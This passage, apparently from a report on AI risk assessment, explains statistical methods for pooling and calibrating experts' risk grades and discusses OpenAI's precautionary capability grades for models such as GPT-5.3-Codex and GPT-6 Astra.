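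The linear pool can exaggerate how worried a typical expert is. The MIT survey's mean of 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities could arise if all 120 experts said roughly that, or if 20 said 90% and 100 said 7.8%. Publishing the median as well would distinguish these cases.

### Experts who share evidence

On a yes-or-no question, neither pool can give a probability above the highest in the panel, even when the experts' independent evidence justifies one. Suppose 1% of similar systems contribute to the harm, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. (The next section covers how to choose this starting figure, called the prior.) A malware analyst, a grid engineer and a model tester each find evidence that is four times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one. Each expert alone would raise the odds to 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%, and either pool would give the same result.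 But if the three pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should be multiplied by 4 three times, which gives 64 to 99, or 39%.

If all three experts had relied only on the same test report, the correct probability would be 3.9%, and multiplying would give a figure ten times too high. Organisers therefore need to know what evidence each expert used before they treat agreement as confirmation.

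Averaging has a problem too, since the usual margin of error, like the MIT survey's intervals, leaves out errors that the experts share. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts are worth about 1.9, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. A margin of error that treats the twenty as independent would be about three times too narrow. For rare harms nobody can measure ρ, since the errors are unknown, but seed questions can at least show whether the experts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

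### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, described in Hanea and Nane's *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021), weights experts by how well they answer seed questions. For each question, an expert usually gives three percentiles of an unknown quantity: a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

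Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions:

| True answer falls | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| at or below the 5th percentile | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| between the 5th and the median | 45% | 4 | 3 |
| between the median and the 95th | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| above the 95th percentile | 5% | 1 | 3 |

The calibration score measures how plausible these counts would be if the expert were calibrated. The analyst calculates

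2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where M is the number of questions, s the observed shares and p the expected ones. This comes to 0.89 for A and 10.6 for B. The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst looks up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is 0.83 for A, the best possible score with ten questions, and 0.014 for B, whose 90% ranges missed half the answers.

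An expert could be calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. It measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over all plausible answers. If plausible answers run from 0 to 100, an expert whose percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If A scores 0.55 for information and B scores 1.1, their products are about 0.46 and 0.015. A gets 97% of the weight even though B's ranges are half as wide. A calibration cutoff of 0.05 would remove B. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' judgements in a linear pool. The analyst can score this pool as if it were another expert and choose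 the cutoff that gives it the best score.

Most experts assessed with this method have scored poorly. In studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05 for calibration. Pooled judgements did much better. Hanea and Nane examined 222 pools from 74 studies, some with equal weights and some with performance weights, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. Choosing the best experts by reputation does not look promising, because in the few studies where experts rated each other, the ratings correlated negatively with performance.

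### Performance weights or equal weights?

Hanea and Nane compared performance weights with equal weights in 63 studies that each had at least ten seed questions. Performance weights gave a clearly better calibration score in 32 studies and equal weights in five. In the other 26, the scores were too close to separate. Performance-weighted pools were also more informative in the vast majority of studies. But this comparison favours performance weights, because the analysts tested the pools on the same questions they had used to set those weights.

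A fairer test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions, for example 80% of them, and score the pools on the rest. Performance weights lose some calibration on this test, but they still have the better combined score because their pools are more informative. Their lead grows with the number of questions used to set the weights. This is good evidence that performance weights improve answers to similar questions. However, nearly all of the evidence comes from people who use the classical model, and the held-out questions are still seed questions, so it doesn't settle whether the advantage extends to rare harms.

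Defenders of equal weights can point out that ten or fifteen questions are too few to measure individual skill. Hanea and Nane give an example in which two experts answer ten questions identically, except that one has four medians that are exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 for calibration and the other scores 0.83, because the model counts a true answer equal to the median in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane warn against reading such a gap as a real difference in calibration, yet it would give the more accurate expert roughly half the other's weight.

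Hanea and Nane agree that equal weights often do well when the aim is a single best estimate, and claim an advantage for performance weights only when the aim is to measure uncertainty. They also recommend equal weights when every expert is very badly calibrated, because the model might otherwise give all the weight to one who is merely less bad. They add that experts with zero weight can still be useful. In a study of melting ice sheets, the best pool gave weight to only two experts, but the others helped to set the range of plausible answers.

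The classical model is hard to apply to AI risk grades mainly because it works with continuous quantities. Cooke proposed a version for discrete answers such as grades, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it. A panel could instead estimate quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and the organisers could work out the grade from the pooled estimates. The seed questions should then require the same kind of estimate. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, ideally about results in the same field that will appear soon after the elicitation, such as next month's count of ransomware attacks. Organisers who can't find that many relevant questions have little basis for weighting the experts unequally.

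### Modelling the raters

If a panel has graded many systems, its past grades show which experts tend to grade high. Suppose five experts grade a new system 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5. The two who chose 5 have probably found nothing unusual if they usually grade two or three levels above their colleagues, but if they normally agree with the others, their grades are a warning that they may have found something the others missed.

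A latent-variable model makes this adjustment systematically. It treats the risk of each system as a hidden number that the grades reveal imperfectly:

P(grade of item i by rater j ≤ k) = logistic(cₖ − θᵢ − sⱼ)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. Here θᵢ is the risk of system i, sⱼ is the strictness of rater j, and cₖ is the cut-point between grades k and k + 1. Raising θᵢ or sⱼ by one unit multiplies the odds of a grade above any given cut-point by e, about 2.7.

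Suppose the cut-points are −2, 0, 2 and 4 and the system's risk is 1. Three raters with different strictness would give these grades with the following probabilities:

| Strictness | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 12% | 38% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| 0 (average) | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 (strict) | 2% | 10% | 38% | 38% | 12% |

The strict rater has a 50% chance of choosing grade 4 or 5 and the lenient one has a 12% chance, for the same system. An analyst works backwards from the grades to find the values of θ, s and c that best explain them. The row for the average rater can then serve as the panel's adjusted grade distribution. It gives the probability that such a rater would choose each grade, not the probability that the system causes harm.

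The analyst needs data that can separate strict raters from risky systems. If one panel grades only one system, a 5 could mean that the raters are strict or that the system is risky. The same problem arises if one team grades systems 1 to 10 and another grades systems 11 to 20, because higher grades from the second team could reflect stricter members or riskier systems. The teams need to grade some systems in common, or at least be connected by a chain of overlapping raters. Raters also have to use every grade. If nobody chooses grade 5, the data put no upper limit on the last cut-point.

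Even with ideal data, the model can only estimate each rater's strictness relative to the others. Adding 1 to every θ and every cut-point leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding 1 to every s and subtracting 1 from every θ. Analysts resolve this ambiguity by convention, such as setting average risk and average strictness to zero. They need outcomes or some other outside standard to detect whether the whole panel is too lenient.

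The many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use to correct marks for strict and lenient markers, has the same structure. It adds up the effects of the item, the rater and any other "facet", such as the criterion being marked. Its usual form compares neighbouring grades:

ln[P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θᵢ + sⱼ − τₖ

where τₖ is the step from grade k − 1 to grade k. Both models assume that a strict rater is equally strict at every level of the scale. A rater who avoids both extreme grades doesn't fit this, and would need personal cut-points.

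The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, assumes that each item has a true grade and gives every rater a table of error rates, such as the chance of choosing 3 when the truth is 2. The analyst guesses the true grades, estimates the error rates from them, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the results settle. The model can represent a rater who confuses grades 2 and 3 but always recognises a 5. With five grades, each rater's table has 20 free numbers, so eight raters require 160, whereas a model that adjusts only for each rater's strictness requires seven. The Dawid–Skene model also ignores the order of the grades, so the analyst has to estimate from the data how much more common it is to mistake a 2 for a 3 than for a 5. A panel that grades a dozen AI systems a year would do better with the strictness-only model.

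In their basic forms, all three models assume that raters' errors are independent after adjusting for strictness or error rates. If most of the panel has read the same misleading report, the model will count their agreement as strong evidence about the system and mark the lone dissenter as unreliable.

### From a distribution to one grade

Even after the panel has an agreed distribution, the institution still has to choose the grade to publish. Here are the results of several rules for the two pools of the four experts and the dissenter:

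| Rule | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable grade | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Least expected loss, if grading too low is 4 times as bad as grading too high | 3 | 3 |
| Grade that contains the average probability of harm | 4 (8.1%) | 3 (3.3%) |
| Least expected loss, if grading too low is 9 times as bad | 5 | 3 |
| Highest grade that the panel can't rule out | 5 | 4 |

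The most probable grade is best if every error is equally bad, and the median is best if an error of two grades is twice as bad as an error of one. Either way, overrating a risk counts as much as underrating it, so neither grade suits a regulator who would rather impose an unnecessary safeguard than miss a catastrophe.

To find the grade with the least expected loss, the regulator must state how bad each error would be. Suppose the loss is 4 points for each grade too low and 1 point for each grade too high. With the linear pool, the expected loss is 2.72 points for publishing grade 2, 2.07 for grade 3, 2.17 for grade 4 and 2.63 for grade 5, so grade 3 is best. For losses of this form, if grading too low is r times as bad as grading too high, the best grade is the lowest one at which the cumulative probability reaches r/(r + 1). This threshold is 80% for a ratio of 4 and 90% for a ratio of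 9.

In the last rule in the table, which is precautionary, "can't rule out" means that the panel sees at least a 5% chance that the system belongs in that grade or a higher one. The rule gives the same result as assuming that grading too low is 19 times as bad as grading too high, since 19/20 is 95%. An institution that uses it has therefore taken a position on how bad each error is relative to the other, whether or not it has discussed the question.

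The choice of pool matters most under the cautious rules, because those rules depend on the small probabilities at the top of the scale. At a ratio of 9, the same five experts' judgements combine into a grade of 5 with one pool and 3 with the other.

### OpenAI's precautionary grades

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no formula for combining the views of its Safety Advisory Group's members into one grade. The group assesses a model's capability level, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and can override the group. Test results inform the grade, but the company also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it has repeatedly given models a grade that it could not show was correct. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out the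 model's abilities.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use other tools, as High for biological and chemical capabilities. For that grade, a model must be able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports no definitive evidence that the system could do this and calls the grade precautionary. Fortune (2025) quotes a defender of the decision, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI then graded gpt-5-thinking the same way for the same reason.

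OpenAI extended this approach to cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* had described GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* reports no definitive evidence that the successor model reaches the High threshold, but treats it as High because the company "cannot rule out the possibility" that it does. The framework doesn't specify how likely that has to be for a model to be treated as High.

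The required probability might be low. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million and that releasing a High model without them would cause an expected loss of $5 billion. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is High exceeds 50/(50 + 5,000), or about 1%. These figures are invented, but with any similar ratio, most of the models that a company treats as High could turn out to be below the High threshold. A count of "High" models is therefore a poor measure of how many have the capability, even if the company judged each one well.

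OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only his post would think OpenAI had found that the model reached that level, when the company had assigned the grade as a precaution.

OpenAI graded GPT-6 Astra in two stages. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out a Critical grade. It tightened security, began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter controls. But it did not give Astra the Critical grade, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted at the time.

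OpenAI graded Astra Critical on 1 September because of further evidence, which included a new test with 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During the test, Astra also found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led trials, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the grade when the company released the model on 3 September.

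"Cannot rule out" was therefore enough for a grade of High but not for Critical. OpenAI did not explain the difference in its statements. One possible reason is that a Critical grade would disrupt its work more. High mainly requires safeguards before release and secure development, whereas under the 2025 framework OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It can be reasonable to wait for stronger evidence before taking a more disruptive step, especially as OpenAI introduced many of the protections in August anyway. But the harm from missing a Critical model is also greater, and a company that sets its own standard of evidence can put off a grade until it is ready for the consequences. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August, between the two statements, that the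 company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

### What to publish beside the grade

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the capability results and its reasons for releasing a major model, though it may redact or summarise them. It doesn't promise to publish the advisers' individual judgements or the probability that a model has reached a threshold. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the advisers agreed on a "High" grade, or whether the probability behind it was 5% or close to 100%.

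A panel could publish both in a short entry. For the four experts and the dissenter, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published grade | 5, as a precaution |
| Most probable grade | 2 |
| Grade distribution | 25%, 42%, 15%, 7%, 11% |
| Individual answers | Four experts put 1% on grade 5 and one put 50%; full distributions attached without names |
| Pool and weights | Linear, equal weights; the logarithmic pool puts 3% on grade 5 |
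| Rule | Highest grade with at least a 5% chance that the system belongs there or higher |
| What is graded | Probability of the defined cyberattack within one year, with present safeguards |
| Shared evidence | All five relied on the developer's test results; two also ran their own tests |
| Calibration | Nobody has tested these experts on seed questions |
| Dissent | The dissenter expects criminals to bypass the safeguards within months; the others expect the developer to repair them in time |
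| What would change the grade | An independent test of the safeguards |

From this entry, a regulator who prefers the median can work out that it would give a grade of 2. The developer can see that the quickest way to lower its grade is to let someone else test its safeguards.

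## How do prior distributions over grades affect the result?

A panel's judgement of an AI system depends partly on what its members expected before they saw any evidence. A prior over grades expresses such expectations as a probability for each grade before anyone considers the particular system. People use the word "prior" for three things. The first is a base rate, the share of similar systems that belong in each grade, which organisers can look up, at least in principle. The second is the raters' own expectations, which raters often don't notice and organisers have to infer from their answers. The third is the starting assumptions an analyst chooses for a statistical model.

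### Bayes' rule with five grades

Suppose that 50% of similar systems belong in grade 1, 30% in grade 2, 15% in grade 3, 4% in grade 4 and 1% in grade 5. A system's true grade is the one whose band contains its actual probability of causing the harm. The panel examines a new system and reports "grade 4". From earlier tests, the organisers know how often the panel reports a 4 for systems of each true grade. Bayes' rule combines the two sets of figures:

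P(true grade k, given the report) = P(k) × P(report, given k) / total

The total is the sum of the products for all five grades, here 8.2%.

| True grade | Base rate | Chance that the panel reports "4" | Product | Result | Result if all grades start at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 18% | 4% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 3.0% | 37% | 17% |
| 4 | 4% | 60% | 2.4% | 29% | 51% |
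| 5 | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 4% | 26% |

Grade 3 is the most probable grade for the system, even though the panel reported a 4. The panel is three times as likely to report a 4 for a grade 4 system as for a grade 3 system, but grade 3 systems are 3.75 times as common. If more than 5% of similar systems belonged in grade 4, then grade 4 would be the most probable.

A cautious regulator might still publish a 4. If grading too low is four times as bad as grading too high, the grade with the least expected loss is 4 when the base rates are used as the prior and 5 with the equal prior.

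More evidence makes the prior less important. If a second panel also reports a 4, and its errors are independent of the first panel's, the probability of grade 4 rises to 65% with the base rates and 73% with the equal prior. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 22 percentage points to 8.

### Which systems are similar?

A base rate requires a reference class, the group of systems that the organisers treat as similar. They could compare a new model with every AI product on the market, with its developer's earlier models, or with all models with similar capabilities. Suppose the most capable models are spread across the five grades in shares of 10%, 25%, 40%, 20% and 5%. The same report of "4" then gives grade 4 a probability of 52% and grade 3 a probability of 35%. The choice of reference class can therefore determine the grade, and a developer has an incentive to propose a broad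 class full of harmless products.

A good reference class consists of systems that share the features that could cause the harm. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these include skill at finding software flaws, the ability to act without supervision, the strength of the safeguards and the kinds of people who have access. Each added requirement makes the class more relevant but leaves fewer systems in it. Wisakanto and colleagues say assessors should use evidence from earlier deployments of comparable systems, but warn that past patterns of harm aren't enough because AI systems can have unprecedented capabilities.

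When capabilities are growing quickly, a base rate from older models will probably be too low. Before September 2026, OpenAI had never graded a model Critical for cybersecurity, so its record would have given Astra a prior of 0% for that grade. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so it can never raise a prior of zero.

Analysts usually avoid giving a grade with no past cases a prior of zero by adding imaginary cases to the record. Suppose a developer has released 20 models and none belonged in grade 5. Adding one imaginary model to each of the five grades gives grade 5 a prior of 1/25, or 4%. Adding a tenth of a model to each gives 0.1/20.5, or about 0.5%. The record can't show which amount is better, so the organisers should calculate the result with both priors and say so if the grade changes.

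The record may also contain past mistakes. In the example above, the panel reports "4" for 8.2% of systems, though only 4% belong in that grade. Organisers who used the panel's old reports as their base rate would start with about twice the right figure. Precautionary grades such as OpenAI's also inflate a base rate.

### Should experts see the base rate before they rate?

People often neglect base rates, even in their own profession. In 1978, Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and nearly half said 95%.

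Showing experts the base rate at the start might prevent this error, but they could also anchor on it. If the organisers chose a poor reference class, every expert would then make the same mistake.

The organisers must also avoid counting the base rate twice. Suppose 1% of similar systems cause a harm, and an expert finds evidence that is 20 times as likely to appear in a system that causes the harm as in one that doesn't. The probability of harm is then about 17%. If the expert reports 17%, which already includes the base rate, but the organisers assume it reflects only the new evidence and apply the base rate again, they will get about 0.2%.

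Experts could instead write down a grade distribution before they open the evidence file, and another after reading it. The organisers would then show them the base rate and let them revise. Suppose an expert at first considers grades 3 and 4 equally likely, and after reading the file considers grade 4 three times as likely. The evidence has tripled the odds of grade 4 relative to grade 3. If the base rates are 15% for grade 3 and 4% for grade 4, the updated odds are 15 to 12 in favour of grade 3, the same as in the table. This works less well for a famous model, because experts will have read about its test results before they receive the file.

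### Equal shares for every option

An expert who knows little about a question may start by giving every option on the form the same probability. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this an ignorance prior and argue that people adjust it too little to reflect what they know. The probability they give an event therefore depends on how the organisers divide up the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence. In the paper's five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

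The wording of a question can have this effect even without a list of options. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, while the second suggests seven.

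*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how much weight participants put on equal shares. It is the difference between the two mean answers divided by the difference between the two equal shares.

| Event | Equal share (yes-or-no wording / list wording) | Mean answer (yes-or-no / list) | Implied weight on equality |
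|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 15% |
| A sports result | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 8% |
| One of 30 shares rises the most | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 4% |
| A weather event covering five of seven days | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 47% |
| A job applicant gets the offer | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 31% |

The question about the job applicant is the most relevant to risk grading because participants had some evidence, an excerpt from a letter of recommendation. The effect for the share price was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the effects were also smaller than in 2003.

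Ding and Feldman found that the wording had no effect in the fourth experiment, in which participants chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $50 if IBM's share price rose the most. With the yes-or-no wording, 21% took the gamble, compared with 24% with the list wording. In 2003, the figures had been 23% and 11%. So there is better evidence that the wording changes the probabilities people state than that it changes their choices.

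Partition dependence is hard to detect from the answers alone. Ding and Feldman also asked for the probability that each event would not happen, and for all but one question the two answers added up to about 100% on average, so checking an expert's probabilities for consistency would not reveal the bias. Asking for a range doesn't remove the bias either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lowest and highest estimates also depended on the partition, though some participants widened their range to cover both ways of dividing the possibilities.

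The task in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* is closer to spreading 100 points over a set of grades. Members of a liberal arts college, many of whom received financial aid themselves, divided aid among households in different income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but they also spread the money across whichever brackets were on the form. The amount that went to households with incomes of $75,000 or less changed a lot when the researchers drew the brackets differently. But these answers were opinions about fairness, and people may have better reasons to spread money evenly than to spread probabilities evenly.

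A simple model shows how much the bias could affect a rare harm. Suppose an expert's answer is a mixture of their real belief and an equal share:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w / number of options

Here w is the weight the expert gives to an equal split across the levels. If w is 30% and the expert believes that a catastrophe has a 1% chance, they will say 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7% on a form with five levels. On a form with only two levels, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they will say 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7%. If the designers split the top level of the five-level form in two, making six levels, the expert will give the two catastrophic levels a total of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 2/6 = 10.7%.

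The weight an expert gives to equal probabilities may depend on how many options the form offers and how much the expert knows. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of how people judge probabilities, treats the ignorance prior much like imaginary cases added to a short record. If an expert's knowledge is worth 12 cases and they add one imaginary case to each of five options, the weight is 5/17, or 29%. With knowledge worth 100 cases, it would be about 5%, which fits the finding that people who know more show less bias. With 12 cases and only two options, the weight would be 2/14, or 14%, so a belief of 1% would become 8% instead of 15.7%.

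### Does this explain the MIT panel's figures?

An expert who divided the points equally among the five severity levels in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the panel's two highest figures under business as usual, 21.5% and 21.0%. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes. The paper suggests that the experts put substantial probability on both the middle and the top of the scale because they were unsure how large the harm would be, not whether it would occur. A bias towards equal shares would produce a similar pattern.

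But the bias can't turn a low belief into 21.5%, because the pull towards equality stops at 20%. If every expert gave equality a weight of 30%, the mean of their real beliefs would be 22.1%, slightly higher than the reported figure. The lower figures would change much more:

| Risk | Business as usual: reported | Business as usual: adjusted | Pragmatic mitigations: reported | Pragmatic mitigations: adjusted |
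|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 22.1% | 12% | 8.6% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 17.1% | 11% | 7.1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 15.1% | 7% | 1.4% |

The 7% for competitive dynamics limits how strong the bias can be, because with an average weight above 35%, equal probabilities alone would have contributed more than 7%. A weight below that limit could still cast doubt on one of the study's main findings, that every risk keeps at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations. A weight of 25% would produce this result even if no expert believed that a catastrophe was possible. The bias would also hide some of the benefit of the mitigations, which reduce the probability of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 58% in the reported figures and by 91% in the adjusted ones.

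The tournament figures don't prove that the MIT experts were biased. An expert could consistently give a 20% chance to a catastrophe as MIT defines it and a 0.1% chance to the far larger kind forecast in the tournaments. The tournaments also drew on different people, whose forecasts may be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in its 2022 tournament, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Language models did significantly better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

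Some forecasters in the tournament must have had almost none of this bias toward equal shares, at least for very unlikely events. An equal share on a yes-or-no question is 50%, so even a 1% weight on it would have kept their answers at 0.5% or higher, but they gave lower figures.

Some of the MIT experts also seem to have avoided it. The discrimination expert mentioned earlier gave catastrophe no points under business as usual, which the mixing model allows only if the weight is zero. The data are public, so anyone can count how many experts did the same and how many put 20 points on every level. But the count wouldn't settle the question, because an expert who puts 20 points on every level may really believe all five are equally likely.

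A randomised experiment could settle whether partition dependence affects the grades. Researchers would give some experts the five-level form and others a form with only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", with the same definition of catastrophe and the same evidence. Without partition dependence, the two groups should give about the same mean probability of catastrophe. If experts put 30% weight on an even split across the options, the mean would be 9 percentage points higher on the two-option form, whatever they believe about the risk. If answers varied as much as those on dangerous capabilities did, the researchers would need roughly 140 experts per form for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Only 120 of the MIT experts rated that risk, so the researchers would have to recruit more people or vary the form across several risks for each expert.

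Organisers who can't run such an experiment can ask each expert about the top level in two ways, some time apart, and publish both answers. If an expert says 7% on one form and 16% on the other, neither answer is reliable enough to show whether the risk is above a 10% threshold.

### Priors on cut-points

The latent-variable model described earlier, which adjusts grades for each rater's strictness, needs priors for each system's risk, each rater's strictness and the cut-points between grades. When every grade has many ratings, these priors hardly affect the result. But panels seldom use the top grade, so the prior may largely determine the cut-point between grades 4 and 5.

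Suppose a panel has made 20 ratings of average systems and never chosen a 5. If the last cut-point is 4, an average rater has a 1.8% chance of giving an average system a 5, and there is a 70% chance of no 5s in 20 independent ratings. If the cut-point is 6, these chances are 0.25% and 95%. The ratings fit both values fairly well, so the estimated cut-point will depend mainly on the analyst's prior.

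The choice has a much larger effect for a riskier system. If the system's risk is 3 on the model's scale, the chance that an average rater gives it a 5 is 27% with a cut-point of 4 and 4.7% with a cut-point of 6. From the same ratings, an institution that publishes the highest grade with at least a 5% chance would publish a 5 with the lower cut-point and a 4 with the higher one.

Few people can say whether a cut-point of 4 or 6 is sensible, but they can discuss how often they would expect each grade. The analyst can convert these expectations into cut-points by taking the logarithm of the odds of each cumulative share. For an average system and an average rater, shares of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% for grades 1 to 5 give cut-points of 0, 1.39, 2.94 and 4.60. The last is ln(99/1), because 99% of grades are 4 or lower.

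Equal prior shares, which some analysts might prefer because they look neutral, would put the last cut-point at 1.39. An average system would then start with a 20% chance of a 5. With little data, the model's estimates would be biased towards equal shares, the same bias that Fox and Clemen found in people. Before fitting any data, the analyst should therefore calculate the grade distribution that the priors imply and ask the organisers whether it seems plausible.

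### The other systems in the batch

Raters may also judge a system by comparing it with the others they have seen. The psychologist Allen Parducci explained such comparisons with his range-frequency theory, published in 1965. In his experiments, people judged the same number to be larger when most of the other numbers in the set were small. According to the theory, a judgement is a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank:

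judgement = w × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

Rank counts from the lowest item, and w is often about one half. Suppose a panel grades nine AI systems using only words such as "low" and "high", and each system has a danger score between 0 and 100. The panel is interested in a system with a score of 40, but the other eight differ between two batches:

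| Batch | Scores | Position in the range | Position by rank | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safer | 0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, **40**, 70, 100 | 40% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Mostly riskier | 0, 30, **40**, 60, 70, 80, 85, 90, 100 | 40% | 25% | 32.5% |

If each of the five grades covers a fifth of the judgement scale, the system gets grade 3 in the safer batch and grade 2 in the riskier one.

Under Bayes' rule, an uncertain rater should consider a new system more likely to be dangerous if most similar systems are dangerous. Range-frequency theory predicts the opposite effect, that grading a system alongside dangerous ones makes it look safer. A panel that grades only the most advanced models could therefore come to regard a very risky one as ordinary, and its grades would shift whenever the mix of models changed.

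Defining grades as probability bands helps because a 3% probability belongs in grade 3 whatever else is in the batch. But if experts first decide that a system is "about average" and then look for a probability to match, their probability will still depend on the other systems in the batch. To reduce this effect, organisers can add the same few reference cases to every batch, give different experts the systems in different orders, and ask for the probability before anyone mentions a grade.

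Forced quotas turn this tendency into a rule. Suppose an institution requires its panel to put 20% of systems in each grade, perhaps because the raters had been giving nearly everything a 3. The panel grades 100 systems, of which 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 belong in grades 1 to 5 respectively. It ranks them perfectly, and each system's probability of causing the harm is at the midpoint of the band for its correct grade on the invented scale.

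| Grade under the quota | True grades of the 20 systems | Expected rate of harm | Band for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twenty from grade 1 | 0.05% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | Twenty from grade 1 | 0.05% | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | Ten from grade 1, ten from grade 2 | 0.3% | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | Twenty from grade 2 | 0.55% | 5% to 20% |
| 5 | Fifteen from grade 3, four from grade 4, one from grade 5 | 7.8% | above 20% |

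Only grade 1 is calibrated, even though the panel ranked the systems correctly. The error is more dangerous when many systems are risky. If 40 of the 100 belonged in grade 5, the quota would force 20 of them into grade 4 or lower. The public would read that these systems had at most a 20% chance of causing the harm, when the real chance was 60%.

Grades assigned under a quota can still help a regulator decide which systems to inspect. If it has enough staff to inspect 20 systems out of 100, a forced ranking can identify the 20 riskiest even if the raters are reluctant to use the top of the scale. The regulator should publish the result as a ranking within that batch, without bands. Otherwise, a developer could get a better grade for the same system by submitting it in a year when its competitors' systems were riskier.

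## Does calibration training improve experts' grades?

An expert can give an AI system the wrong grade by misjudging the probability of harm, or by estimating it well and then choosing a grade that doesn't match. Calibration training addresses the first mistake: people practise estimating probabilities and then see how often they were right. Frame-of-reference training addresses the second by having people grade examples and then showing them the grade each one should have received. Experiments have found benefits from both, but on tasks that are much easier to score than AI risk.

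### What calibration training contains

The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024) takes three to four hours and includes 200 general-knowledge questions over six tests. For half of the questions, trainees say whether a statement is true and how confident they are, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. For the other half, they give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth.

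After each test, trainees get outcome feedback, which gives the right answers, and performance feedback, which compares their confidence with their results. For example, a trainee might learn that only 26 (65%) of the 40 answers they gave with 80% confidence were right. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't help people tell likely answers from unlikely ones. Teaching them about the subject matter helped them do this but increased their overconfidence.

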